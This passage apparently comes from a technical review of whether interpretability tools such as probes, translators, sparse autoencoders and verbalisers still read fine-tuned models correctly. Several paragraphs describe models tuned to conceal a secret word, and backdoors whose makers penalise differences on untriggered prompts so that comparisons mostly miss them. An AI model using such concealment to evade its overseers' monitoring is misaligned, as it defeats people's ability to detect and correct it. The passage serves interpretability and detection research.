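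Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

The probe is evaluated by AUC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. On the successors, it changed by −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from a separate benchmark, OR-Bench. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Under distillation, directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, rotated by similar amounts.

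If rotation alone weakened the probes, those on the distilled models should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation available to a newly trained probe. They kept 88 to 98%. A likely reason is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the direction the probe reads, where it doesn't affect the score.

A translator is less likely than a single probe to miss a rotation, because it uses many directions to score the whole vocabulary, and the rotation may change the score of some token. The effect depends on how close the competing tokens' scores are. In the toy model with "cat", "dog" and "the", rotating the translated state (2, 0) by 30 degrees gives (1.73, 1). The top token is still "cat", and the KL divergence is only 0.15 bits. But the same rotation turns (1.2, 1) into (0.54, 1.47), which changes the top token from "cat" to "dog".

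Adding a constant to every score also leaves AUC unchanged, but it can change KL divergence. The distilled models show signs of such a shift. At a fixed threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts as unsafe on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones, although the ranking of prompts had hardly changed. A similar shift in a translator's input would make b out of date even if A still worked, and retraining b alone would fix this with little compute.

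Sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool, have had mixed results after fine-tuning. According to Tsatsos, an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance when its reconstructions replaced the real hidden states, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat version itself. But on the original Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's states poorly.

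The kind of training seems to matter as well as the amount. The distilled models' hidden states had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the base models. Tsatsos found similarities of at least 0.9998 in checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning. Transferred translators should work on these checkpoints almost exactly as they do on the base models.

### When a frozen tool stops working

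Continued training can also break a probe quickly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The information was still in the hidden states. An affine map from the new states to the old ones restored the probes in all nine cases, while a rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Dingeto's models were small, with at most 160 million parameters, but Dingeto notes that Duan (2026) found the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

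The same repair should work for translators. If the base model's state is approximately Mh′ + c, where h′ is the fine-tuned model's state, the old translator gives

A(Mh′ + c) + b = (AM)h′ + (Ac + b)

This is again a matrix and a bias vector, so correcting the middle layer's drift produces an ordinary translator with new values. A change in the final layer's basis would need a second correction after A. Repairing a probe avoids collecting new labelled examples, but translators are trained without labels, so repairing one saves less.

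A drop in a frozen tool's accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes the same distinction for probes on successive versions of OLMo-2-7B. The accuracy of frozen probes changed differently from that of probes refitted at each stage.

### Light and heavy fine-tuning

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared light and heavy fine-tuning directly. They used two language models, a verbaliser that describes a hidden state in words and a second model that reconstructs the state from the description. The score is the fraction of variance the reconstruction explains, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

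The light fine-tunes included 20 versions of each of four models, trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved the hidden states on neutral sentences and on prompts that asked for the secret word. They expressed this as a squared distance relative to the usual variation between neutral prompts.

| Model | Median shift, neutral → secret-word prompts | Change in score, neutral → secret-word prompts |
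|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 → 0.300 | +0.091 → +0.101 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.097 → 0.263 | +0.045 → −0.019 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.101 → 0.516 | +0.048 → −0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.177 → 0.720 | −0.075 → −0.309 |

The tool kept working on three of the four models and became clearly worse on Llama. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the difference. The shift on Gemma 3 27B was more than two thirds as large as on Llama, but the loss was only about a seventh as large.

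The heavily retrained model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Its developers continued pretraining the Qwen2.5 base model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and then instruction-tuned it. The verbaliser trained for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not usable on it. The two models were instruction-tuned separately, so this comparison includes the effects of both rounds of tuning as well as the extra pretraining.

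These results suggest that reusing the original translators is a reasonable first choice after light fine-tuning and a poor one after trillions of further tokens. They do not show how much further training would make translators fail. Translators might keep working after more training than verbalisers do, because a translator needs only the part of the hidden state that affects the next token, while a verbaliser has to describe the whole state.

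### Why a small average can hide a large change

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in rare situations while leaving most of its predictions unchanged. Suppose the transferred lens misses a new behaviour completely, adding 10 bits of KL divergence on each affected token, but only one token in 10,000 is affected. The average KL divergence rises by 0.001 bits per token, or 0.00025 bits per byte. This is about a thousandth of the worst gap on Vicuna and far too small to notice in such a test.

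The same problem occurs with real data in Llama 3.3 70B. Checking the verbaliser only on neutral sentences would have given a loss of 0.075, about a quarter of the loss on prompts about the secret word.

Developers of a malicious model can make the change even harder to find. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. When fine-tuning also penalised differences from the base model on prompts without the trigger, comparing the two models' outputs or hidden states on ordinary text mostly failed to reveal the backdoor.

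The choice of text also matters for repairs. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between the hidden states of different models, including base and instruction-tuned ones, and used them to transfer a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. This rose to 102% when they also fitted the map on unlabelled prompts of the kind the direction acts on.

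A native lens can also miss a behaviour that is rare in its training text, because the behaviour has almost no influence on its loss. Both lenses could then make the same mistake, and the gap between them would be zero. The direct test is to compare the transferred lens with the fine-tuned model's own output on prompts that produce the behaviour, but this requires knowing those prompts.
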